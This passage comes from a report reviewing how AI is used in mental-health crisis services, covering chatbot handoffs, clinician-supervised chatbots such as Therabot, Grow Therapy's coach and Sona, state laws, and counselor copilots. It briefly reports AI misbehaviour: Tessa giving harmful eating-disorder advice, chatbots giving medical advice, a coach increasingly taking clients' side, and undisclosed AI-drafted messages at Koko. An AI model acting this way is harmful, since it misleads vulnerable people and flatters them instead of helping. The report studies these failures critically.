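The saving in assessment time is believable, because it almost disappeared when clinicians did not have full answers in advance. About 3 percent of chatbot users gave only the minimum information, and their assessments took 52.8 minutes, almost as long as those of patients who came by other routes. Part of the saving was also planned, because the services used the questionnaire scores to book shorter appointments for milder cases.

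The difference in recovery is much harder to attribute to the handoff. Among patients who used the chatbot but gave no additional clinical information, 46.9 percent recovered, 19.5 percentage points more than among patients who came by other routes. Almost two-thirds of the difference therefore remained without the additional information. People who refer themselves through a chatbot may differ from those whose doctor refers them, for example in how motivated they are.

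Rollwage and colleagues adjusted their results for severity, which they measured by the level of treatment the service assigned. The service assigns that level after the assessment, which the chatbot's information may have influenced. To defend their result, they cite a related study in which services that adopted the chatbot had better recovery rates than matched services without it, a difference that self-selection by patients would not explain. The main study did not randomly assign patients to a route, and only 153 of those who withheld clinical information finished treatment, so its estimate of the information's effect on recovery is rough.

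The very high rate of agreement suggests that most people will share clinical details when they understand what the details are for, but this may not hold in a crisis. When Limbic tested the chatbot with 32 former patients, 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found them emotionally difficult. A crisis handoff should collect only what the counselor needs for the first few minutes.

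### How many people reach a helpline

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) tracked each step of a cold referral. From March 2022, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning and a chatbot with scripted replies. The chatbot offered information about Stop It Now, a service with an anonymous helpline for people worried about their attraction to such material. About 80 percent of those who engaged with the chatbot pressed buttons instead of typing.

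| Step | Number | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the chatbot appeared | 2.77 million | – |
| Requests for information | 1,656 | 0.06% |
| People who clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 428 | 26% |
| People identified as contacting the helpline | 46 | 11% |

The 46 people contacted the helpline at least 68 times between them. All of these numbers are approximate. One person could account for many sessions, and the website's operator counted only 2.2 million sessions with a warning. Callers didn't have to say what had prompted them, so the helpline may have missed some. But some of the callers it did count described warnings on other websites, and others may have called without visiting the Stop It Now website first.

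Most of these users were looking for illegal material rather than help, so the very large drop-off at the first step does not predict what a suicidal person would do. The later drop-offs are more relevant because they happened after users had asked for information.

Some reasons were practical. Use of the chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. Monday to Thursday and 5 p.m. on Friday, and didn't open at weekends. Stop It Now's live chat was open only 18 hours a week. The chatbot also dealt badly with about half of the typed conversations the researchers examined. The researchers recommend letting users switch directly from the chatbot to live chat with a person, and suggest that a new sister helpline in Australia could cover nights in Britain.

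Completed contacts did not always lead to help, although a service that counts successful transfers would count them all. Some callers wanted support to change their behavior, but others were panicking about the police or wanted the staff to remove the warning from their screens, and a few called to waste the counselors' time.

The project also aimed to deter searches and may have done better at that. The share of searches that triggered a warning fell over the period, though the researchers had no data from before the warnings began.

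### Preparing someone to talk to a person

Longer opening hours won't help people who are afraid to talk to anyone. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. About a third of the respondents used a chatbot because no professional or friend was available at the time, 33 percent because they feared being judged, and 26 percent because they didn't want to burden anyone. In 40 percent of cases, the crisis had started with a painful event in a relationship, sometimes with the person the respondent would normally have turned to. One respondent's problem was with a boyfriend who was also their only support.

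A warm transfer solves the first of these difficulties by connecting the person with someone who is awake, but a stranger's sudden arrival could make things worse for someone who fears judgment.

Afterward, 20 percent of respondents sought professional care, 18 percent talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22 percent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One respondent grew frustrated by the repetition and went to sleep. Zuromski and colleagues' review reports a similar finding, but it may come from the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

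Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many people in crisis want help but aren't yet ready to ask another person for it. They propose "bridge conversations", in which a chatbot helps someone choose one person to contact, practice what to say and plan when to say it. One advocate suggested that the chatbot ask whether the user had a place or person to go to for support the next day. The researchers warn that bridge conversations may not suit someone who needs immediate help, and may require the chatbot to collect and keep more sensitive information than a simple referral would.

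The survey can't show that the chatbots caused people to seek help. It relied on respondents' memories, had no comparison group, and recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity whose readers may be more willing than most to seek care. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. The team included Microsoft staff, and Kaveladze and Ghosh, who also worked on the proposal to model chatbots on community helpers.

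Neither this survey nor the reThink evaluation compared a warm transfer with a cold referral. The AMIE and Limbic studies tested how information reaches a clinician before an appointment or a decision. None of these studies was a trial of a crisis transfer from an AI to a person, and none measured whether people were safer afterward. A useful trial would take people who agreed to human help and randomly assign them to a warm transfer or a phone number. It would record how many spoke to a counselor and how they were some weeks later, including those who never got through.

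A handoff note may provide some of the benefit without a transfer. A chatbot could give Maya a copy of the note, which she could correct and paste into a helpline's chat when she felt ready. She would not have to explain her situation again, and the two services would not need a data-sharing agreement. The counselor would have to remember that an AI wrote the first draft.

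## AI that talks to clients while clinicians supervise

After a handoff, a counselor takes over the conversation, but in some newer mental health services the AI keeps talking to the client for weeks or months while clinicians supervise it. How well they can protect the client depends largely on when they see a bad reply from the AI.

If a clinician has to approve each reply before the AI sends it, a client who writes at 2 a.m. must wait until a clinician is on duty. The client gets an answer at once if clinicians read the replies afterward, but may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it.

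A service with many clients can instead have software read the conversations and alert an on-call clinician when it detects danger. The clinician then sees only what the software flags.

Developers also limit the risk by excluding some people, often those with suicidal thoughts or psychosis. This may be wise in an early trial, but the results can't show how the chatbot would respond to them.

### The Therabot trial

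Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 American adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

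After four weeks, average scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group, according to the National Elf Service's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. A fall of five points or more generally counts as clinically meaningful. For anxiety and weight concerns, the groups differed at four weeks by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large.

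Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives a 51 percent reduction in depressive symptoms with Therabot, but doesn't subtract the improvement among people on the waiting list, which at eight weeks was more than half as large. The participants also knew which group they were in, and about 27 percent were receiving other treatment. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it did not compare Therabot with a therapist.

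Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it, and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate. Jacobson, the senior researcher, monitored all the messages himself, with the participants' consent, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice.

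Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* and called this trial's approach the most rigorous "human-in-the-loop" approach among them. In this report, the term means that a person must approve a reply before it takes effect. The trial didn't require that, so its supervision counts here as thorough monitoring.

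Sources differ on whom the trial excluded. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists as exclusions people being treated for active suicidality and those with bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues say the trial excluded people for suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Either way, the 15 safety interventions happened in a group from which the researchers had tried to exclude the people at highest risk.

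### Therabot without its staff

About 95 percent of the 106 people in the Therabot group used the app, and they sent 260 messages each on average, or roughly 26,000 in all. Staff made 13 corrections, or about one per 2,000 replies if Therabot replied once to each message. At 15 seconds a reply, they would have needed about 109 hours to read everything in the trial. If 100,000 similar people used Therabot for as long, the same rates would produce about 12,000 corrections and 14,000 safety interventions, and staff would need more than 100,000 hours to read everything.

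Without the staff, a participant who received bad medical advice would probably have kept believing it. Therabot had a model that screened messages for signs of a crisis, but the participant would have had to act on any referral alone.

The improvement in symptoms in the Therabot trial might well have occurred without staff supervision. Staff intervened 28 times, so at least 78 of the 106 participants never heard from them about a safety concern or a correction, and the contacts are unlikely to explain much of the average benefit. Participants did know that someone was reading, which may have affected what they wrote and how long they kept using Therabot. The trial's safety record, however, reflects Therabot and its staff together, so it doesn't show how safe Therabot would be alone. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, has said that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously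 in mental health care.

Valley News (2026) reports that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether the public would get it. He and Jacobson have founded a company to bring it to market, so they have a financial interest in its success. Two other products, unrelated to the Dartmouth trial, are also called Therabot.

A commercial version may not be the same software either. Olisaeloka and colleagues say the tested version was adapted from two existing models, Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, but Heinz told Valley News that his team had trained its own model from scratch. If the company switches to a newer model, it will have to measure the error rate again.

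### Alerts to a client's own therapist

Reading every message may also be less safe than it sounds. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians who watch for rare errors soon lose concentration and miss the serious ones. They describe an alternative at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Its AI coach has held about 350,000 conversations with clients between therapy sessions.

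One language model writes the coach's reply while a second checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off at any time.

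The alert reaches someone who knows the client, which few crisis services can offer. But a therapist with a full day of appointments isn't on call for crises, so a client who triggers an alert at midnight could lose access to the coach and have only a phone number until morning. Scult and colleagues don't report how many alerts the system sent or how quickly therapists responded.

Grow Therapy's clinicians also review a sample of conversations afterward, focusing on those with a safety alert or a low score from software. They found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and engineers adjusted the threshold. They also noticed that the coach increasingly took the client's side in disputes with other people. The team traced part of this problem to the coach's memory of earlier conversation and shortened that memory, after which the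 coach scored better. A clinician approving one reply at a time could easily have missed the problem, because each reply might have seemed just sympathetic.

Clinicians were about four times as likely to give a conversation a poor rating if the software had marked it as low quality. Scult and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many poor conversations the software missed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

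### When the client doesn't answer the phone

Sona, a wellness chatbot, has its own clinical team for emergencies. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) measured how often that team reached the people it was worried about.

New users answered a depression questionnaire that asked how often they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer to that question other than "not at all" displayed crisis numbers and sent an alert to a Slack channel. The first available clinician claimed the case by posting an "eyes" emoji, then phoned the user to ask directly about suicide. In the second phase of the study, an AI model also read each transcript and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm.

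| | April 2026 group | July 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours when the questionnaire ran | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. | 24 hours, five days a week |
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time until outreach began | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly, but the questionnaire ran only when they were at work, and they never reached most of the people who had triggered an alert. When someone didn't answer, the clinicians emailed a list of resources and phoned up to three more times over the next three days. In the second phase they also began sending text messages, which may explain some of the improvement. But participants in that phase, unlike those in the first, had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the study can't isolate the effect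 of texting.

Part of the difficulty may have been that the AI model read a transcript only after the conversation had ended, when the user might already have put the phone away. Grow Therapy's system checks each message as it arrives and can alert the therapist while the client is still there. If Sona did the same, a clinician could join the chat instead of making an unexpected call.

Supervision would also require considerable staffing. The second group generated 284 alerts in 30 days, 50 from conversations and the rest from questionnaires. At that rate, 100,000 similar users would generate about 44,000 alerts a month. Many of the people flagged would be in no immediate danger, because the questionnaire also picks up passing thoughts, but a clinician has to speak to them to find out.

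Unanswered calls can also lead to a check by local emergency services. The team's protocol provided for requesting one if someone told a clinician that they were thinking of killing themselves at that moment and the team could not then confirm their safety.

### Few reported harms in the later trials

Other recent studies report almost no serious harm, but most give only limited reassurance. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of Ash, a chatbot that its maker trained on therapy transcripts and similar material. Automatic safeguards flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises. Clinicians confirmed that all 76 were real and that Ash had directed the user to suitable help. They also checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none.

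That is a good result, but finding no missed crises in 1,200 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.25 percent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number checked. At that rate, the roughly 7,400 sessions without a flag would include about 18 missed crises, and the safeguards' sensitivity would be about 80 percent instead of 100. The study also excluded anyone who reported more than the two mildest kinds of suicidal thoughts on the Columbia scale. It had no control group, so it can't show whether Ash caused the improvement in users' depression and anxiety. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

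A much larger randomized trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 distressed university students in Israel. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a human support team on duty at all hours, and signs of acute distress trigger an alert so that a person can step in. Baranwal (2026) reports in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* that the trial found no serious adverse effects.

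After 12 weeks, Kai had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Group therapy therefore did no better for anxiety than waiting, so Kai's advantage over it is less impressive. Like Therabot, Kai produced its benefit with people supervising it.

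Woebot Health took a more restrictive approach in a two-week trial of a generative version of its chatbot. Software screened users' messages, drew answers from a curated library where it could, and checked generated text before anyone saw it. Olisaeloka and colleagues report four instances of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. The trial protocol (Woebot Health, 2023) excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or were thinking of suicide with a plan or intent.

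In several smaller studies, the supervisors had little to do. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, which excluded higher-risk users, 8 percent of participants triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* added a chatbot to group therapy and let the therapists monitor it, but no alerts occurred. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), researchers reviewed messages daily and flagged nobody. These results show that supervision is manageable when emergencies are rare, but the studies did not test how the same staff would handle a real one.

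A low count of adverse events also depends on what researchers count as one. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot, and only two formally monitored them. For example, Olisaeloka and colleagues treat 13 corrected replies in the Therabot trial as adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the same trial as having none.

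### Tessa and the limits of an earlier trial

Even a well-run trial can become irrelevant if the software changes. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, which grew out of a scripted eating disorder program that researchers had tested in a trial. The association then closed its human-staffed helpline. The software had changed since the trial, and Tessa gave users harmful advice. The association withdrew it in 2023.

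Before anyone uses a scripted chatbot, a clinician can read everything it might write. That is impossible once the software generates its own replies, and a trial of the scripted version no longer shows that the chatbot is safe. Closing the helpline made the mistake more serious, because users who doubted Tessa's advice could no longer ask helpline staff about it.

Grow Therapy tests each new version of its AI coach's instructions on simulated conversations before clients use it, then compares it with the current version in real use. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more of their medication than prescribed. These tests are useful, but the company chooses them and decides what counts as a pass.

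### State laws on AI therapy

A 2025 Illinois law allows therapists to use AI for administrative support but prohibits it from conducting therapeutic communication with clients. A licensed professional must review any therapeutic decisions that AI helps to make. Scult and colleagues note that Nevada and Utah have also passed laws that restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care.

Under Vermont's H.816, which became law in June 2026, AI may write mental health advice for patients only if a licensed professional checks it before they receive it, according to Valley News. Illinois goes further and forbids AI from conducting therapeutic conversations. Therabot's staff read its replies only after participants had received them, so the trial's arrangement would seem to violate both laws if a clinic offered it as therapy.

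In New Hampshire, state senator Howard Pearl proposed treating AI mental health tools as unlicensed practice, but the interested parties couldn't agree and legislators sent the bill to a study committee. Pearl told Valley News that licensing was "perhaps a workaround" for a federal executive order that discourages states from regulating AI directly.

All these laws depend on what counts as therapy. Grow Therapy's coach draws on cognitive behavioral therapy and similar methods, but the company presents it as practice between sessions, not treatment. Glasner and colleagues call Sona a "benign wellness tool", yet a fifth of the second group reported thoughts of death or self-harm when they joined. A law that relies on a company's description could miss a product whose users need as much protection as therapy clients do.

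### Why device regulation is difficult

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health. Jacobson testified at the meeting. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the committee emphasized monitoring products after they go on sale, defining adverse events specific to AI and giving users a way to reach a human in a crisis. These measures would address the main gaps in the trials, but the committee's recommendations do not bind companies.

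Valley News reported in August 2026 that no federal agency had settled who oversees these chatbots. Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve Therabot, because the agency is used to products that stay the same and a chatbot keeps changing. The Tessa case suggests that these changes are a reason to regulate, since someone should check the software again after each one. A regulator could approve a testing procedure that the company must repeat after each update, instead of approving one fixed version.

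The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has guidance on digital mental health products, with standards for safety and for reporting adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that this guidance needs adapting for AI that holds conversations on its own.

### General chatbots and the case against a ban

Critics of therapy laws can point out that these laws restrict clinician-supervised chatbots but not ChatGPT. The psychiatrist John Torous told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that millions of Americans each week were using AI tools not designed for mental health support (Eck, 2026, *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*). Many will not find a therapist instead, since nearly half of psychologists in a 2025 American Psychological Association survey had no openings for new patients. A ban on supervised chatbots could therefore push some people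 toward unsupervised ones.

Defenders of Vermont's law can reply that a therapist's license carries obligations to the client. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in New Hampshire, told Valley News that he has a fiduciary duty to act in a patient's best interests and that an app doesn't. A clinic that lets software conduct its therapy is relying on the trust that comes with a license, and ChatGPT has no license. States can regulate other chatbots separately, as California and New York have done with companion chatbots. Vermont's law has a limited purpose, and its sponsor, Daisy Berbeco, says it is "not to regulate companies."

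It is also uncertain how much clients lose if a ban leaves them with a general chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. The differences in depression and anxiety between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good, and symptom scores don't measure what a clinician does in an emergency.

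The reply justifies holding clinics to a higher standard than ChatGPT, but not a ban that applies however well a clinic supervises its chatbot. A state could let chatbots talk to clients directly if the clinic keeps clinicians on call and publishes what share of clients they reach after an alert. Sona's clinicians began trying within about 11 minutes but reached fewer than half.

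## AI that drafts and advises while a counselor replies

A copilot reverses the roles of Therabot and its staff, since the counselor writes to the client and the AI only advises. Researchers have tested three designs, which differ mainly in how much the counselor still has to write. Suppose a client says that work is getting more stressful every day:

| Design | What the AI offers | What the counselor does |
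|---|---|---|
| Complete draft | A whole reply, ready to send | Sends, edits or discards it |
| Small edits | Changes to a reply the counselor has begun, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!" | Writes first, then accepts or ignores each change |
| Retrieved examples | Replies that other counselors sent in similar conversations | Reads them, then writes a reply |

If the AI writes a complete draft, a tired counselor can send it without thinking about the client. The other two designs make that harder, but they save less work.

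### Complete drafts on an Indian helpline

Only the first design has been widely used in live crisis conversations. The Vandrevala Foundation, which runs the Indian WhatsApp line that Pham and colleagues studied, introduced its copilot in March 2025 and made it available to more than 200 counselors. Managers encourage them to use it but don't require it. The researchers surveyed 56 counselors, interviewed 20, watched eight at work and analyzed 27,778 drafts that counselors had edited before sending.

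All but one of the 56 counselors called the copilot helpful, 89 percent expected to keep using it, and 79 percent felt less stress during crisis conversations. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees described using it when they were stuck. One said that they tended to speed up and forget empathy under pressure, and that the drafts reminded them. Another had not noticed that a client's husband was absent from the story until a draft mentioned it.

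The survey probably overstates this enthusiasm. It went only to counselors who had used the copilot for at least a month, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up. It also took place within about three months of the launch. The helpline's leadership helped recruit participants, so some may have hesitated to criticize a tool their managers had promoted.

Complaints were mostly about the quality of the drafts. In the survey's open questions, 23 percent of counselors mentioned repetitive replies and 18 percent mentioned drafts that missed the context. One interviewee said the copilot had suggested coping techniques "way too soon".

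### What counselors took out

Pham and colleagues examined what counselors did with the drafts, starting with 94,209 messages that 108 counselors had sent while using the copilot. They excluded cases in which the counselor had rejected the draft or sent it nearly unchanged, which left 27,778 edited messages (29.5 percent).

The other 70.5 percent includes both drafts that counselors sent almost unchanged and drafts they threw away, and the researchers don't report how many there were of each. Counselors could have sent nearly all of these drafts, which would be worrying because it would mean about seven drafts in ten went out without real revision. The published figures also fit a more reassuring possibility, that counselors rejected nearly all of this group and rewrote almost every draft they used.

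An AI model sorted the edits by type. In 55 percent of the edited messages, the counselor removed a question, and in 26 percent they changed one. A third of the edits removed expressions of empathy, while only 7.5 percent added any. Some of the counselors the researchers watched cut early questions so that the client could lead the conversation.

In a crisis, though, a few questions are essential. The categories don't distinguish safety questions from others, so deleting a question about suicide would count the same as deleting "What would you like to focus on?" Measuring whether editing makes the drafts safer would require counting those two kinds of edit separately.

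Counselors disagreed about how much the copilot helped with clients at risk of suicide or self-injury. Eleven of the 56 said it helped most in these cases, and eight said it helped least. Thirty-eight agreed that it helped them keep clients physically safe, but these included only nine of the 20 counselors with less than six months' experience and 29 of the 36 others. One experienced counselor, who often handles three clients at a time, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks. A newer volunteer who takes one client at a time disagreed: "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot."

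Workload may explain much of this. A counselor with three suicidal clients can easily forget a question, while one with a single client loses time waiting for a draft and correcting it. Experienced counselors may also spot a draft's mistakes faster. Either explanation would favor giving the copilot to experienced counselors first, but most of the other survey results suggest that newcomers feel they gain at least as much from it.

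The study did not measure what happened to clients. Pham and colleagues mention earlier work at the same helpline in which the copilot improved counseling on 23 measures of quality, but they cite no publication for it. Readers can't give that claim much weight without knowing who rated the conversations, what they compared and whether the 23 measures included safety.

### Small edits to a supporter's own reply

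The evidence for small edits comes from a randomized trial outside crisis work. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested a tool called HAILEY with 300 users of TalkLife, a website where people with mental health problems support one another. All 300 had a short lesson on empathy and then replied to ten old TalkLife posts. The researchers randomly gave 139 access to HAILEY, which suggests sentences to insert or replace on request. The other 161 wrote unaided.

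Other TalkLife users then compared the replies. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 47 percent of the time and the unaided one 37 percent of the time, and rated the rest equal. A software measure of empathy, on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the unaided ones 1.48, which is the paper's headline increase of 19.6 percent. Both scores are low. The posts' original replies on TalkLife averaged 1.11, so the lesson, the participants' motivation or taking part in a study made more difference than HAILEY did.

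People who found the task difficult appeared to gain most, with an increase of 39 percent compared with 12 percent for everyone else. But the researchers asked about difficulty only after the task, when using HAILEY could already have changed the answer, and this weakens the comparison. They asked about previous peer support experience before the task, and the pattern was similar. Newcomers gained 34 percent and experienced supporters 13 percent.

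Few participants relied entirely on HAILEY. Among the 116 whose behavior fitted a single pattern, 22 percent never asked for a suggestion, and fewer than 3 percent asked every time and always used what they got. Those who never asked scored only 1.13, which Sharma and colleagues take to mean that the AI could have helped them. But people who wrote without access to HAILEY averaged 1.48, so those who never asked were probably weaker or less interested writers to begin with.

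Some participants complained that the suggestions were worded as if the supporter had been through the same problem as the person they were answering. A supporter who clicked "insert" on such a sentence would be claiming an experience they never had. This is a serious fault on a peer support site, where shared experience is much of what people come for.

The trial also can't show that anyone felt better, because the researchers ran it outside TalkLife for safety and the people who wrote the posts never saw the new replies. The researchers also removed posts about suicide and self-harm. The Indian results give another reason for caution about empathy scores. Counselors there removed expressions of empathy more than four times as often as they added them, so such scores may favor sentences that a counselor would cut from a live conversation.

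### Examples from past conversations at 113

113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, tested the third design with real clients. When a counselor asks for help, the tool converts the latest part of the conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, then searches 3,816 earlier chats that clients had rated positively for the closest matches. The counselor sees the five best matches, each with the three messages before it and the reply another counselor gave. The designers disabled copy and paste so that counselors had to type any reply themselves.

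In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 27 counselors to have access to the tool and 21 to work as usual. After each shift, counselors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. Those with the tool averaged 7.54 and those without it 7.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Response times did not differ significantly either, at 44 seconds in conversations where counselors used the tool and 47 seconds in the others.

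The trial was too small to show whether the tool works. Salmi and colleagues had calculated that they needed 74 counselors, but 25 of the first 40 who signed up never completed a questionnaire, and the final analysis covered 167 shifts. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from one point worse to about a quarter of a point better. The real range is wider because each counselor rated several shifts. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial did not measure how clients fared.

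Counselors also often asked for help at the wrong moment. The researchers could examine 180 requests, and 152 remained after they removed those at the very start or end of a chat. In 88 of these, the counselor had already replied, the client was still typing, or nothing had changed since the last request. In the other 64, two of the paper's authors judged that the tool had offered something useful 53 times, and counselors copied or borrowed from it in 36 of those. The tool did best with short questions and worst with long personal accounts, for which it returned equally long examples that counselors had no time to read.

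Salmi and colleagues interpret the many requests that counselors made after replying as a lack of trust, and say these requests defeated the tool's purpose. But the counselors may have been checking their own work against what colleagues wrote in the same situation, which is a good way to learn. This might help a counselor's next client, though not the one who has just received the reply.

Conversations in which counselors used the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the rest. The researchers suggest that counselors wanted help with harder cases. That may be right, but a longer conversation also gives a counselor more chances to use the tool.

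A person wrote every example, so the tool can't invent a reply, but some examples may still be poor. Clients rate whole chats, so a chat with a positive rating may contain several poor replies. Clients who left in anger or despair may not have rated anything.

### When clients suspect an AI

Clients can suspect that an AI is involved when none is. In the unassisted Indian conversations that Shah and colleagues analyzed, the share in which a client voiced this suspicion rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. The automated messages that open many chats may have prompted some of this suspicion, but clients also became suspicious when counselors failed to answer a question, repeated themselves or wrote something impersonal.

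In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study, young adults with suicidal thoughts similarly described human counselors whose texts felt robotic or too general. Repetition and missed context are also the faults that Indian counselors found most often in the copilot's drafts, so a counselor who sends those drafts with little editing may raise more suspicion. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether suspicion rose after the copilot was introduced, but interviewees in 14 of their 20 interviews mentioned counselors using it less after clients had asked whether they were talking to an AI.

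How the counselor answers that question seems to matter. Counselors offered reassurance in 975 of the 1,157 conversations with suspicious clients, and 82 percent of the clients they reassured then became less suspicious or moved on. When counselors steered back to the client's problem without answering, 48 percent moved on, and the rest pressed the point, got frustrated or left. Counselors chose which approach to take, so the clients they reassured may have been easier to satisfy, but it makes sense that people dislike having the question ignored.

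One counselor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!" and could say so because the helpline's rules prohibited unapproved AI. The same sentence would be misleading if the counselor had a copilot's draft on the screen. A counselor could instead say that they are a person who sometimes uses software to help with wording. Neither study tested how clients would react to that. The Social Science Research Council describes an Australian survey in which both the general public and users of Lifeline overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system, but the comparison did not include a person assisted by software.

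### Koko and "simulated empathy"

In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer support service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had provided support to about 4,000 people with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Gizmodo reported that users giving support could ask "Koko Bot" for a reply, then edit, send or reject it. In posts quoted by Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris wrote that people rated messages written with AI significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. But he wrote that "it didn't work" once recipients learned that a machine had helped to write the messages.

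Critics questioned what recipients had agreed to. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that recipients did not appear to have been warned beforehand. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding, saying Koko explained the feature when people joined and labeled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The bioethicist Art Caplan considered it unclear whether people had consented. He said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that the test was "highly unethical" if they had not, and he wanted an independent committee to review such work.

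Morris's two accounts are hard to reconcile. If every message carried the label, people could see it when they gave their high ratings, so it's unclear what they learned later that changed their minds. Perhaps many hadn't noticed the label. Koko stopped after a few days and about 30,000 messages because, as Morris told Gizmodo, the experience "felt kind of sterile". A founder's posts about his own product are weak evidence either way. Still, the episode is a warning to any service that plans to judge a copilot by client ratings, which may stay high only while clients don't know a copilot is being used.

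### Losing skill and gaining it

Seventy percent of the counselors in the Indian survey thought the copilot had improved their skills. Pham and colleagues also found worries about losing skills in 11 of the 20 interviews. A counselor can hold both views, because working from drafts may improve their replies now but leave them less able to write without help later. Some counselors were concerned about moving to phone calls, where they would have no drafts to work from. One volunteer avoided the copilot to learn the work.

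The belief that the AI improved skills was strongest among counselors with less than six months' experience and declined steadily with seniority. Beginners have more to learn but are also the least able to tell whether they are learning. The survey measured only opinions, and tests in other medical fields have linked routine use of AI to a decline in clinicians' performance without it.

Experience alone doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) followed Crisis Text Line volunteers through at least 125 conversations each. An AI model scored how well each conversation ended, and 36 percent of the volunteers did no better in their latest 50 than in their first 50. The researchers then looked for "downturns", the points in a failed conversation where the predicted chance that the texter would leave abruptly rose most after the counselor's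 reply. Changes in how volunteers later handled similar moments were a better sign of improvement than changes at random points, but predictions of who improved were at most 65 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

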